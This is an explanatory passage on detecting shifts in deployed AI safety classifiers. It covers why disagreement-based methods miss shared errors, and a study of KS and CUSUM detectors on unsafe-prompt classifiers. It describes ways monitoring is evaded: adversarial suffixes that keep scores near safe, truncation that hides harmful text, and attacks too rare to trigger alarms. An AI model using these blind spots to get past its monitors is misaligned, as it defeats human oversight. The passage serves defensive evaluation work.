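The mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M with two classes. It searches all models in a chosen family that fit the training data well and finds the one that disagrees most with the base model. The real program only samples, and may draw predictions that no such model would make.

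The proof also assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same. Disagreement between models can't reveal a change in that rule, such as when a harmless phrase becomes code for an attack and the same text needs a different label.

If the labelling rule stays the same and the base model's accuracy falls, the correct rule disagrees with the base model more than before. A family of models that includes the correct rule must therefore contain at least one model that shows this extra disagreement. If every model in the family makes the same mistake, the family doesn't include the correct rule, and the search may find no extra disagreement.

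The proof doesn't show the reverse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues say this holds if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new data. That distance is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Disagreement therefore can't rise by more than κ, so the condition can never be met.

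Detection can also fail because the method compares only the largest disagreements. Suppose one alternative model disagrees with the base model on 1% of familiar inputs and 6% of new ones, while another disagrees on 8% of familiar inputs and 2% of new ones. The largest disagreement falls from 8% to 6%, so the method raises no alarm, although the first model's disagreement has risen sixfold. Nguyen and colleagues prove that larger batches don't solve this problem. A more accurate base model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives fit the training data equally well.

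The real program has another weakness, which comes from how it draws labels. If the base model gives its answer a probability of 60%, roughly 40% of the draws will disagree with that answer, but at 99%, only about 1% will. A batch of confident mistakes can therefore look as healthy as a batch of confident correct answers.

Disagreement methods such as DivDis and Detectron can't expose an error that all the candidate models share. A ramp test of a pressure transmitter doesn't have this limitation, because a fast reference sensor supplies the correct reading. DivDis and Detectron look for models that disagree on given inputs, whereas active fault diagnosis looks for an input that separates known models.

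The closest equivalent to the ramp test is to insert labelled attacks into the monitors' normal traffic. This can reveal a shared error because the tester knows the right answer, but it covers only the types of attack the tester thought to include.

### Watching for changed scores in use

An operator can also watch for changes in a monitor's scores without comparing models. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, using four classifiers that score how unsafe a prompt is.

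The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the two samples in the share of scores below any value. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest ones are, the statistic is at least 0.35. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams with no shift.

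Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. In 86.8% of the 800 runs, the detector raised an alarm after the shift began and stayed quiet on a matching stream without a shift. In every other run, it gave a false alarm, either before the shift began or by raising an alarm on both streams. With a window of 100 scores, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts.

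The delay depended on both the classifier and the shift, so a delay measured on one classifier does not reliably predict the delay on another. For paraphrased requests, the delay averaged 28 prompts with the DeBERTa classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma. For prompts with added text designed to fool DeBERTa, it was 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma.

Leong stresses that the test measures whether the detector catches changed scores, not lost accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that judged all of them correctly would also have triggered the alarm. In one of the five types of shift, the software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text. The harmful passage came later in 200 of the 300 texts, so the classifiers scored only harmless text in those cases, but the detector still raised alarms under this shift.

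A successful attack may hardly change the scores. Leong also tested 22 prompts with added text that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. The detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the prompts scored about 0.01, like the harmless ones, though 22 is also a small number of prompts for this kind of detector to pick up.

In real use, a new kind of attack may make up only a small share of traffic. In a simulation, the detector caught the change in 80% of runs only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

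Ordinary variety in traffic can cause false alarms too. When Leong mixed conversations, creative writing and computer code into the harmless prompts, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold again on mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run but hardly changed in another.

An operator should set the threshold on traffic similar to what the detector will receive in use. People should check a sample of that traffic first, because the detector will treat any new kind of attack already in the sample as normal.
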